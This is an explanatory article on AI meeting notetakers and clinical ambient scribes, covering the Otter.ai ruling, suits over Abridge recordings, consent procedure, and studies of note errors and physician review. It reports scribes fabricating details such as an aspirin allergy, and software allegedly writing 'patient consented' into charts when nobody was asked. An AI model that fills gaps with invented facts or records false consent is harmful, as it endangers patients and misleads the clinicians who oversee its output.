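Otter.ai sells a meeting assistant that joins video calls as an extra participant and transcribes them. Seven people from California, Illinois and Washington sued, alleging that the company recorded them without everyone's consent, kept the recordings and voiceprints, and trained its software on them. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, let the main claims go forward. She was ruling on Otter's motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, and they have not yet been proven.

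According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the judge allowed the claims under the federal Wiretap Act, California's Invasion of Privacy Act and the Illinois biometric law to proceed, along with claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. She dismissed the claims under federal and Californian computer-hacking laws and under Washington's privacy act, as well as the common-law privacy claims of every plaintiff but one. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she gave the plaintiffs permission to amend, so some of the dismissed claims may return.

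Otter's main defence was that the meeting's host had invited its notetaker. A participant can't eavesdrop on her own conversation, and she may use a tool to record it. An earlier case, *Graham v. Noom*, had applied this to software, treating a vendor as its client's own recorder if it acts only as an extension of that client. The judge didn't reject that principle, but she found that it didn't fit the allegations against Otter. A company that keeps conversations and trains on them is using them for its own commercial purposes, which makes it a third party under section 631.

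Suppose the furniture company's sales manager brings a notetaker into a call with the hotel. If the vendor only transcribes the call and returns the text, it resembles the manager's own tape recorder, but if it also trains on the call, it resembles an eavesdropper. The hotel's staff see the same extra name on the screen either way, and the manager may not know which kind of vendor he has hired unless he has read its terms.

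A reasonable objection to this is that wiretap laws are about listening in while people talk, and training happens later. A stenographer who sells a copy of her transcript the following week has done something wrong, but it seems she was still acting as a stenographer when she made it. Perhaps the law should punish the sale instead. The objection is weaker if a vendor planned from the beginning to use the calls, because it was then recording partly for its own purposes. That is closer to what the plaintiffs allege about Otter.

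The same allegation mattered to the federal claim. Otter relied on the consent of one party, which is normally enough under the one-party rule. The plaintiffs invoked the exception for recordings made for a tortious purpose. Otter replied that its purpose was to make money, and the judge wrote that "committing a tort and seeking a profit are not mutually exclusive."

For section 632, the all-party rule, the content of the conversation mattered more. One plaintiff described a call with a medical professional about "deeply personal medical information", which the judge accepted as confidential. Two others had only called their conversations "private" or "sensitive", which she found insufficient. Almost any consultation would meet the standard, so the ruling's limits would rarely help a clinic. A vendor's promise not to train AI on the recordings would not exempt the clinic from section 632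 either, because the section requires everyone's consent regardless of who owns the recorder.

Other judges have disagreed about how to classify similar vendors. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes a case about a voice assistant that took telephone orders for Domino's. Judge Susan Illston preferred a "capability" test, under which a vendor is a third party if it can use the conversation for its own purposes, so a vendor that has never trained on a call might still count as one. But in Midpage's summary of *Miguel Esparza v. Charter Communications*, the court treated an AI vendor as Charter's agent and therefore as a participant. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) surveyed the early rulings in May and found no bright-line rule.

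People on a call can object to a notetaker if they can see it. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) describes a proposed class action filed in July against Granola, whose software captures sound directly from the user's computer without adding a visible participant to the call. The plaintiffs allege that Granola designed the product so that users could record without telling everyone.

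### The suits against hospitals

Jose Saucedo went to a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego in July 2025. He alleges that he learned only from his medical notes that the clinic had recorded the appointment with Abridge, and that the notes stated that he "consented" although nobody had asked him. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports his claim that Abridge inserted such statements into charts automatically. By his account, the clinic apologised when he complained and told him that the recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. In his proposed class action, he estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp has declined to comment.

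If the allegation about the chart is true, it casts doubt on more than one patient's record. A hospital would normally answer a suit like this by producing its consent entries. But if the software writes "patient consented" into every note by default, the entry is the same whether the patient agreed or was never asked, so the hospital can't use it as evidence. The doctor would also have signed a false statement even though he was in the room, probably because it looked like boilerplate.

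On 8 April 2026, three patients filed a proposed class action against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, also over Abridge. They allege that they received no clear notice that an AI tool would record them or that the audio would leave the clinic. Their lawyers at Potter Handy treat the recording as a violation of the Invasion of Privacy Act and the sending of the audio as a separate violation of the medical confidentiality act. The hospitals could respond to the second claim by arguing that drafting the patient's own note is one of the "certain reasonable and limited uses" of medical information that the confidentiality act permits.

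The plaintiffs allege less about training than the plaintiffs in the Otter case. They allege, "upon information and belief", that the handling of recordings "may involve" access for model improvement, troubleshooting and quality checks. They may not need a stronger claim, because if they can prove that a clinic recorded a confidential consultation without asking, the all-party rule applies whatever the vendor did next. The case will then depend on what each doctor said before starting the recorder, and on whether anyone can prove it.

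### Interruptions and refusals

Suppose the husband comes in ten minutes late. His wife has agreed to the recording, but in California her consent doesn't cover his voice. The doctor should pause the recorder, tell him about it and ask for his consent. If he objects, the doctor can leave it off while he is in the room and type the remark about her breathing by hand, since his right to refuse being recorded doesn't give him a say over whether the doctor writes down her symptoms.

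There is also a practical reason to tell a patient's companion about the recording, because the companion's health details can end up in the patient's record. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) observed or interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto. One doctor described a patient who brought his wife along and mentioned that her leg hurt too. The AI scribe added her leg pain to his note, although nobody had asked her anything.

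A patient may change her mind after the recording has started. One of the Toronto doctors had a patient who first agreed to the scribe and later asked for it to be turned off. Another had a patient with a very sensitive problem who didn't want a recording even after the doctor promised to delete it. If a patient withdraws consent after ten minutes, the doctor can easily stop the microphone, but those ten minutes may already be on the vendor's servers. He should therefore ask whether she wants him to stop recording from then on or to discard the whole recording, and he needs a button that discards it.

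A partial recording can also produce a misleading note. If a doctor wonders aloud about a thyroid test and decides against it after the recorder stops, the draft may still include the test. After a patient withdraws consent, it is safer to discard the draft and any orders the software has prepared from it, and write the note by hand. Training a model on the recording is worse, because deleting the recording doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it. A vendor that trains on recordings should at least wait until the visit is over and the patient has had time to reconsider.

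The hardest case is a doctor who won't see patients who refuse to be recorded. He can reasonably argue that patients don't get to choose his record system or his keyboard, and that an AI scribe may let him see more people. He may also have a wrist injury that makes typing hard. A patient who dislikes his methods can find another doctor, if there is one.

Often, though, a patient can't see another specialist soon. If she would have to wait four months for one, her agreeing to be recorded shows mainly that she needs the appointment. UC Davis Health tells patients that refusing won't affect their care, which seems the right default for any clinic that is the only realistic choice. If a doctor has good reasons to record and the patient could see a colleague nearby, he could perhaps make recording a condition of treatment, provided he says so when she books. He has no comparable reason to require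 that she let the recording be used for training, because he can treat her just as well without that.

### A consent step that works

The chief obstacle to asking properly is time. In the Toronto study, 15 of the 17 doctors described introducing the scribe and asking for consent as a burden. One doctor at a walk-in clinic needed two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit to explain the tool to a new patient. The UCLA trial's rough estimate is that a scribe saves around 80 seconds on each note it drafts, so it would take two to four visits to save that much time. Doctors under such pressure will shorten the explanation, and some may skip it and simply start recording.

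Lawrence and colleagues propose seeking consent in two steps. The clinic provides the explanation before the visit, through the front desk or the online patient portal, and the clinician confirms the patient's answer in the room. This accommodates both sides of a disagreement in their interviews. Some clinicians wanted staff to ask at check-in, where one patient thought people would feel less pressure. Other clinicians wanted to ask just before starting the recording, because anything else felt "sneaky". Nobody seems to have tested whether patients understand more, or refuse more freely, with two steps than with one.

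The advance message should name the vendor and explain who can hear the recording and when the vendor deletes it. Permission to train on the recording should be a separate question with no box ticked in advance. Lawrence and colleagues also suggest partial consent, so that a patient could accept the scribe for a routine check-up and decline it for a mental health assessment.

In the room, the doctor might then say, "I'd like to record us so that an outside company's software can draft my notes. Shall I use it, or would you rather I typed?" At four words a second, that takes about six seconds. Offering to type makes it easier to refuse, since the patient can choose typing instead of saying no. The doctor should ask everyone present, and anyone who comes in later.

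The log should contain the time, the people who were asked, their answers, the version of the explanation they received and the name of the person who asked. That person, not the scribe, should make the entry, and it should stay blank until then. A spoken yes on the recording is a poor substitute, because the recorder would have to be running before the patient agreed to it, and the evidence would disappear when the vendor deleted the audio. The log should also include refusals. If a doctor has logged a thousand consents and no refusals, the clinic should find out how he asks.

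A patient's refusal has different effects depending on what she was asked to approve. If she refuses to be recorded, the microphone stays off and the doctor types notes as the visit goes on. The same happens if she accepts a recorder but not the vendor, and the product sends its audio outside the clinic. If she refuses only to let her recording be used for training, the doctor can use the scribe, but the vendor has to delete the recording once it has served its purpose. The clinic needs that requirement in the contract before it offers patients the choice. If the vendor can't keep one patient's audio out of its training data, the clinic has to leave the scribe off for her or buy a different one. If she declines a referral to the sleep clinic, the doctor doesn't send it, even if he clearly promised it on the recording.

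## Errors between what was said and what is written

The draft note of the blood-pressure visit may already contain errors when the doctor opens it. Speech recognition can get words wrong, and the language model can get their meaning wrong when it writes the note. For each of six types of error, the table gives an invented case from this visit and a real case. The real cases of omission and wrong speaker come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

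| Type | What goes wrong | In the blood-pressure visit | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | A word or number turns into a similar one | "Amlodipine" becomes "amiloride", a different blood-pressure drug | Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet |
| Omission | Something relevant is missing | The note leaves out her tiredness | The note left out a patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication |
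| Fabrication | The note contains something that nobody said and nothing supports | "Chest clear", though nobody listened to her chest | The note mentioned disturbed sleep, which had not come up |
| Wrong speaker | A remark or fact goes to the wrong person | The patient, not her husband, reports that she stops breathing | A spouse's anxiety medication appeared as the patient's own |
| Wrong certainty | A possibility or a plan becomes a fact | Sleep apnoea appears as a diagnosis, before any test for it | A choice between two antibiotics became two issued prescriptions |
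| Retracted plan recorded as done | An idea that someone dropped appears as carried out | "Thyroid test ordered" | A splint that the clinician had ruled out appeared as applied |

It is rarely clear from the finished note where an error began. If the speaker said "Cetraben" and the note has "cetirizine", the speech recognition may have transcribed the word wrongly, or the language model may have replaced a correct transcription with a more common drug. The remedy depends on which one caused the error, since a better microphone won't help if the model changes a correctly transcribed word.

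In the splint case, the strangest of the six, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, which holds the thumb still, and immediately said that it would be a brace instead. The note read "Thumb spica applied". The software had treated the first proposal as the final decision. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into the published lists of scribe errors, because the clinician had said the words, so the software did not make them up, and it did not turn a yes into a no. They saw the error in only one consultation, although two of the three scribes made it, so nobody knows how common it is. But people often propose something aloud and then drop it, as the doctor did with the thyroid test and the sales manager did with the hotel's discount.

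### A census of three scribes

In August 2026 Fox and colleagues published the most detailed count of these errors so far. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. None of the consultations involved a real patient. In 57 of them, British clinicians saw actors, and another 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The team wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those it planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribes B and C received audio. Scribe A received a transcript and produced two notes per consultation in different formats, which brought the total to 565.

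AI models did most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute these candidates. Each model read the full note and the full transcript, with instructions to reject the candidate if the note was at all defensible. If the two disagreed, a third model decided. This left 618 of the 5,898 candidates, about one in ten.

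These surviving findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3 per cent of the notes (95 per cent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6 per cent). Different searches often found the same mistake, so the 618 findings probably represent about 265 distinct errors. This duplication can't inflate the share of notes, because each note counts once however many findings it has.

Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had kept. A physician on the team accepted 20 of 21 kept candidates, and a clinician from outside the study accepted 12 of 12. This suggests that the models seldom flagged an error that was not there. But the clinicians also accepted all 13 of the rejected candidates that Fox and colleagues had mixed in. They accepted 45 of 46 candidates in total, so they may have been inclined to agree with anything presented as an error. If they were judging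 carefully, the models rejected many real errors, and the figure of 31.3 per cent is too low.

### Where the errors cluster

The largest group of findings, 111 from 33 consultations, concerned allergies and medication. One clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. In the most alarming case, a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

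Invented identities came next, with 93 findings from 34 consultations. A patient who gave his name as John Smith was recorded as a 32-year-old woman. Another, whose name was inaudible, was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. A clinic whose scribe takes the name and sex from the patient's record would probably see few errors like these. But as with the aspirin allergy, the software filled a gap in the recording with a specific detail. If the note had read "allergies: inaudible", the doctor would have known to ask again. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes flagged a gap, so it is unclear how often they filled one with an invented detail instead.

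Other errors appeared in only one or two products. Scribe A sometimes left out the diagnosis. In one case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice for it but not the diagnosis. Scribes B and C turned expressions such as "yesterday" into calendar dates. They also recorded physical examinations in notes from ten telephone consultations. In one consultation, the clinician said that an examination would normally happen at this point but wasn't possible, yet Scribe C's note had a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash.

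All three scribes sometimes recorded a planned investigation as already done, with 32 such findings from 11 consultations. In one, the patient still had to arrange an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) with reception, but the note recorded it as performed that day. An error like this could prevent the test from happening, because nobody relying on the note would have a reason to book it. The first sign of the error may be a doctor looking for a result that doesn't exist.

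Fox and colleagues graded 476 of the findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. The earlier stages had already removed most of the trivial errors, so this count does not show that most errors in AI notes are critical.

### What the 31.3 per cent leaves out

The scribes received no patient record, though many clinics connect theirs to one. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8 per cent. This is only a rough estimate for a connected scribe, because a record might also prevent other errors or introduce new ones when it disagrees with the conversation.

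The result also depends on the mix of consultations. For the same three products, the share was 43.4 per cent for the British recordings, 28.3 per cent for the American visits, 18.3 per cent for the team's scripts with planted difficulties and 13.5 per cent for its other scripts. The share could be even higher in real clinics than in the British recordings, because real conversations are longer and messier. No one wrote notes by hand from the same consultations, so a hospital can't use the census to judge whether its doctors would have made fewer mistakes.

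Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so a finding that scribes need careful evaluation suits its business. But they have published their prompts and all 618 findings, so readers can check the evidence from the transcripts. The notes are not public, and the products are not named.

### How the instruction changes the rate

The second half of the study gives reason for caution about the first. Fox and colleagues took the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes and had Claude Opus 5 judge them again, changing only the instruction.

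The original, sceptical instruction was to reject a candidate error if at all possible, and whenever there was doubt. The new, everyday instruction was to accept it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model accepted 9.3 per cent of the candidates under the sceptical instruction and 79.0 per cent under the everyday one.

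| Who judged | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Sceptical | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Sceptical | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Sceptical | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Everyday | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Given the same sceptical instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The procedure with two models and a tiebreak gave almost the same count as Claude Opus 5 alone.

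The two rows record answers to different questions, so neither can be called the correct one. The difference is clear for text under the wrong heading, where Claude Opus 5 accepted 88.5 per cent of candidates under the everyday instruction and the sceptical panel accepted 4.3 per cent. A blood-pressure reading in the family-history section is easy to defend because it is accurate and in the note, but most doctors would still want to move it.

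The everyday figure may be too high because a model asked whether someone would want a list of supposed errors fixed may agree too readily. The clinicians who accepted all 13 rejected candidates seem to support the everyday standard, but they may also have agreed too readily. Fox and colleagues don't claim to know the true rate, and their data can't establish it.

One vendor could therefore advertise errors in 28 per cent of notes and a rival report errors in 55 per cent of the same notes. Even the ranking of products can depend on the instruction. Under the sceptical instruction, the panel accepted 4.5 times as large a share of candidate errors for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the everyday instruction, the ratio was only 1.2, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks. Fox and colleagues cite a similar result from a vendor's preprint, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4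 per cent of a set of AI notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2 per cent.

Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues mention another study, from researchers affiliated with a vendor, in which 1.47 per cent of the sentences in AI-written notes contained a hallucination. If a note has 30 sentences and each has an independent 1.47 per cent chance of containing one, the chance that the note has at least one is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster in bad notes, so the true share would be lower, but it would still be much closer to the earlier figure of one note in three than the per-sentence rate suggests.

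Anyone who quotes an error rate should therefore give the unit, the kind of conversation, who judged the notes and what counted as an error. A hospital that wants to compare two scribes should run both on the same conversations and have the same people judge the notes by the same written rule. It also needs enough notes, because Fox and colleagues warn that a sample of about 115 would be too small to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

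### What people count as errors

Taylor and colleagues recruited 31 doctors at UC Davis Health, all volunteers, to rate AI-drafted notes of their own visits. The doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of them. They found omissions in 18 per cent of the rated drafts, counting anything missing that they would have included if writing the note without AI. They found hallucinations in 11.5 per cent. In 9.3 per cent they found what Taylor and colleagues call accidental inclusions, where the draft misused or misattributed something that someone actually said. They reported bias in four drafts.

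The doctors also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 for a negligible risk to 5 for a serious and imminent one. Most errors scored between 1 and 3. A note that recorded an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) scored 2. But 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3 per cent) had an error that scored 4 or 5, such as an instruction to start aspirin when that was not part of the plan. If the rated drafts were typical, the 31 doctors received about 400 such drafts in two months, but the sample may not have been typical because most of the doctors rated fewer than the 20 drafts they had agreed to.

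Thirty-two per cent of the drafts lost points for at least one error, almost exactly the share in the three-scribe census. This is probably a coincidence, since the doctors were working from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, while the AI models had a complete transcript. Doctors left 14.9 per cent of a larger set of 960 drafts unedited. Many of those may not have needed any changes, since most of the rated drafts had nothing wrong with them, though it could also mean that the doctors weren't reading carefully.

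A smaller study found errors in a much larger share of notes. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) describes a test of two commercial scribes on scripts from 11 real outpatient visits. A junior doctor and a researcher read each script aloud while the scribe listened, and the junior doctor then checked the draft for errors. The junior doctors found 127 errors in 44 drafts, and 31 of the drafts (70 per cent) had at least one. They had just read the conversation aloud and were there to find errors, which would push the count up, although the products may also have been worse.

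Omissions were 83 per cent of the first product's errors and 54 per cent of the second's, while a quarter of the second product's errors were irrelevant or misplaced text. A doctor who switches from one to the other would have to learn to look for different mistakes. Biro suggests that omissions may be the hardest to spot because the reader has to remember what is missing.

In the three-scribe census, by contrast, omissions were only 23.1 per cent of the findings. The method explains much of this gap. A reviewer can show that a dose is wrong by pointing to the transcript, but a sceptic can nearly always argue that a missing fact didn't need to be in the note. The panel accepted 32.2 per cent of the candidate findings about doses and other measured values, and 6.1 per cent of those about omissions. Fox and colleagues examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected ten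 of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A clinician who reads only the plan would still miss a warning that appears only in the history.

The gap between the two studies nearly disappears when the measure is the share of notes with at least one omission, which was 15.4 per cent in the census and 18 per cent at UC Davis.

### How human notes compare

An error rate for AI notes alone doesn't show whether clinicians do better. In the spring of 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs health care for American veterans, compared the two. They gave audio recordings of five standardised primary-care visits to 11 AI scribes and to 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses (UW Medicine, 2026). NEJM Clinician adds that some recordings were harder to follow because speakers had accents in two, one was noisy, and both people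 wore masks in one.

Raters scored each note out of 50 for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, without knowing who had written it. According to epocrates, the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain whose recording had background noise, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3. Reddy and colleagues concluded, as quoted in The Hospitalist, that an AI scribe's output is a draft that "requires review and editing".

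The study is good evidence that people can write better notes than AI scribes from the same recording, especially when the recording is poor. It is weaker evidence about ordinary clinics, because the clinicians were writing about somebody else's recorded visit for a study of note quality, and a doctor with a full waiting room may write much less. A doctor in the room can also see the patient and ask her to repeat herself. That would help when the recording is noisy, but it would help a doctor who corrects an AI draft as much as one who writes the note from scratch.

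Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two raters applied the original version of this scoring scale to the same emergency-department notes and hardly agreed. Such disagreement usually obscures a difference between two groups, so it is unlikely to have produced the 23-point gap by itself. However, the raters may have recognised AI-written prose and marked it down.

Human notes also contain apparent fabrications. In a vendor's comparison, which Fox and colleagues also cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31 per cent of AI notes and 20 per cent of physicians' notes for the same visits. Reviewers may have flagged some of the physicians' notes for facts that the doctor knew from elsewhere and nobody said aloud. If so, they may also have flagged some of the AI notes for content that was not fabricated.

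### The Ontario audit

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province tested AI scribes before letting vendors sell them to its doctors through an approved list. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. All 20 vendors that the agency later approved had made at least one kind of error.

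Twelve of the 20 scribes wrote down a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, including referrals for therapy and blood tests that were not in the recordings. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. These are counts of vendors, not notes. With two notes per vendor, the wrong drug appeared in at least 12 and at most 24 of the 40 notes. This evidence therefore does not show that 60 per cent of AI notes contain the wrong drug.

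The test probably made the products look better than they are. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but the Auditor General points out that nothing prevented a vendor from running a recording several times or changing the result. That makes the wrong drugs in the notes more surprising, because a vendor that wanted to cheat could have caught these errors by listening to the recording.

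The errors counted for little in the decision. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4 per cent, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30 per cent. A vendor needed 371 points in total, but there was no minimum for accuracy, so a scribe could have scored zero on it and still been approved.

Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors occurred in testing and not in use with patients. That is true, and the audit does not show that any patient was harmed. But tests are meant to predict what will happen in use, and the province approved the products that made these errors. The vendors may have improved them since, though the audit contains no later test that would show it.

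In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use scribes argue that the headlines about hallucinations missed the bigger problem: Supply Ontario had relied on vendors' unverified claims. The two problems are hard to separate, because a buyer who expects some errors needs to know how many and of what kind, and the vendor's word is a poor substitute for a test the buyer has watched.

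### How one error spreads

An error in a draft note can harm the patient more easily once other documents draw on the note. In *AI Scribe Safety*, a short opinion article that was not peer reviewed, Sorin and Klang (2026) write that the error can spread to a later note, a referral, an order, a billing code, a disease registry or another AI tool.

Suppose the draft note for the blood-pressure visit lists sleep apnoea as a diagnosis, and the doctor signs it. The referral letter takes its history from the note, so the sleep clinic reads that the patient has a known disorder and may book her for a discussion of treatment when she needs a test. Billing software turns the diagnosis into a code and sends it to her insurer. At her next visit, a colleague's note includes the list of diagnoses copied from the first. A year later she needs an operation, and an AI tool summarises her record for the anaesthetist.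 It finds sleep apnoea in four places, which looks like strong evidence, but all four entries come from one remark by her husband.

Checking the summary against the record wouldn't reveal the error, because the two match perfectly. Fox and colleagues cite an AI checker that had access to patients' records and agreed with clinicians on 93.2 per cent of the statements it checked in hospital summaries, but a checker of this kind can catch only differences between the summary and the record. Only the original recording or transcript, or the memory of someone who was there, could reveal this error, and the vendor may have deleted the recording within a month.

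Each type of error spreads differently. A note that records a splint nobody fitted can lead to a charge on the patient's bill. A wrong dose can pass from one medication list to the next. An omission leaves nothing to copy and can't contradict anything. If the first note leaves out the woman's tiredness, the next doctor may think it is new or never ask about it. Sorin and Klang add that when a note omits the reason for a plan, a later doctor may follow the plan without knowing why. Errors can also spread through office records. If the furniture company's minutes list the hotel's discount as agreed, an assistant that prepares the next agenda from them may ask who will tell the hotel.

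Nobody seems to have measured how often an AI scribe's error spreads like this, or how often someone stops it. Sorin and Klang call for studies that follow errors from the visit through every later document. Copying is very common and long predates AI scribes. A 2010 study of hospital records, cited by Fox and colleagues, found that 54 to 78 per cent of the text in successive notes was duplicated from earlier ones.

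If the doctor notices the error a month after signing and corrects his note, the letter at the sleep clinic, the insurer's code and his colleague's note stay as they were. The next AI summary will draw on the corrected note and several documents that still list sleep apnoea.

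## What reviewers catch and what they miss

The usual answer to worries about these errors is that the note is only a draft, and a doctor signs it before anyone relies on it. The argument that "a professional signs every summary, so errors are caught" needs four premises:

1. The signer reads the summary before signing it.
2. The signer remembers what people said, or can look it up.
3. The signer notices what is missing as well as what is wrong.
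4. The signer has time to correct it.

If each of the four premises held for 90% of notes and the failures were independent, all four would hold for about 66% of notes (0.9⁴). This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because failures will tend to occur in the same rushed notes, and a doctor who has forgotten the visit can still spot an impossible dose. But the signature has to serve four purposes, and evidence that it serves one well isn't evidence about the other three.

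### The figure in favour of the signature

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, states that human review makes a meaningful difference and cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Those figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which concerns dictation, not AI scribes.

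The study followed 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcripts from the audio and counted the errors at each stage. They classed an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care.

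| Stage | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in all 217 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The number of notes with a significant error fell by 121, and most of that drop (106) came before the doctor saw the text. Transcriptionists were paid to find mistakes and could listen to the recording. A clinic that gives its doctors an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so the relevant comparison is between the last two rows, where the doctors roughly halved the number of notes with a significant error.

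Halving the number of errors is still useful, especially as the transcriptionists had already removed most of them. But these doctors were reviewing their own dictation, whereas a doctor who reviews a scribe's draft is reading someone else's account of a conversation.

Some doctors apparently signed notes without reading them. Transcriptionists marked inaudible words with a blank and question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4 per cent) still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Perhaps a few doctors saw the blank, couldn't remember the word and signed anyway.

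The time people spend checking AI output also varies a great deal outside medicine. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, describes a study of social workers in 17 British local authorities by the Ada Lovelace Institute, where she is an associate director. Some spent a few minutes checking what the AI had written and others spent hours. The social workers had caught serious mistakes, including false reports of suicidal thoughts. Parker doesn't say whether the slower checkers caught more, and some of them may have had longer conversations to check.

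### Remembering the visit

In the invented clinic, the doctor might open the draft at six in the evening, after seeing twenty patients. He will probably remember raising the amlodipine dose, because he made that decision. He is less likely to remember whether he ruled out the thyroid test aloud, or whether the wife or the husband mentioned her breathing. In the dictation study, half the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours after the text came back, and one went unsigned for 146 days.

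Doctors can catch some errors without remembering the conversation. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used Abridge's scribe. The clinicians described a draft that gave the patient a spouse's organ transplant, and another that included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come into the room to talk about it. A doctor who knows the patient will see that both are wrong, but knowing the patient won't help him catch a draft that says "tired for two days" when the patient said "tired for weeks."

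If the product keeps a transcript, the clinician can check what was said. A fifteen-minute visit might produce 2,000 words, which take more than eight minutes to read at four words a second. He won't do that for twenty patients, so he will only look up what he already doubts.

### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

The clearest test of whether doctors notice errors showed them the source on screen, so they didn't have to rely on memory. Biro and colleagues published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises it. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it, and four of the 18 drafts contained an error.

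According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one reply had a typing error in a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Each of the 20 physicians reviewed four AI-drafted replies that contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed 66.6 per cent of the errors, so about 53 of the 80 faulty replies went out uncorrected. Only one physician fixed all four. Afterwards, 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's drafts and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use.

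Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 13 missed the error in each, at least four must have edited the reply without fixing the error. A hospital that treats an edit as proof of review would have counted those physicians as having reviewed the draft carefully.

The experiment is small, and the physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting for an answer, or more careful because researchers were watching. All 20 worked from drafts, so the results can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made alone. A doctor who hadn't heard about the new vaccine guidance would have given the old advice without a draft too. Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation for the ketoacidosis error, which only five of the 20 physicians flagged, because the child's symptoms were in the message.

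Researchers disagree about whether omissions are harder for people to catch than other errors. O'Kane and colleagues, like Biro, suspect they are. But Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians in this simulation caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

Both could be right. The message describing the signs of a clot was in front of the physician, so he could work out that the reply lacked a warning, but when a scribe leaves out the woman's tiredness, nothing on the screen mentions it. Four errors are also too few to reveal a modest difference between the two kinds of error. The simulation shows that doctors miss many errors even with the source in view, but it doesn't show how well they catch omissions from a conversation that ended hours ago.

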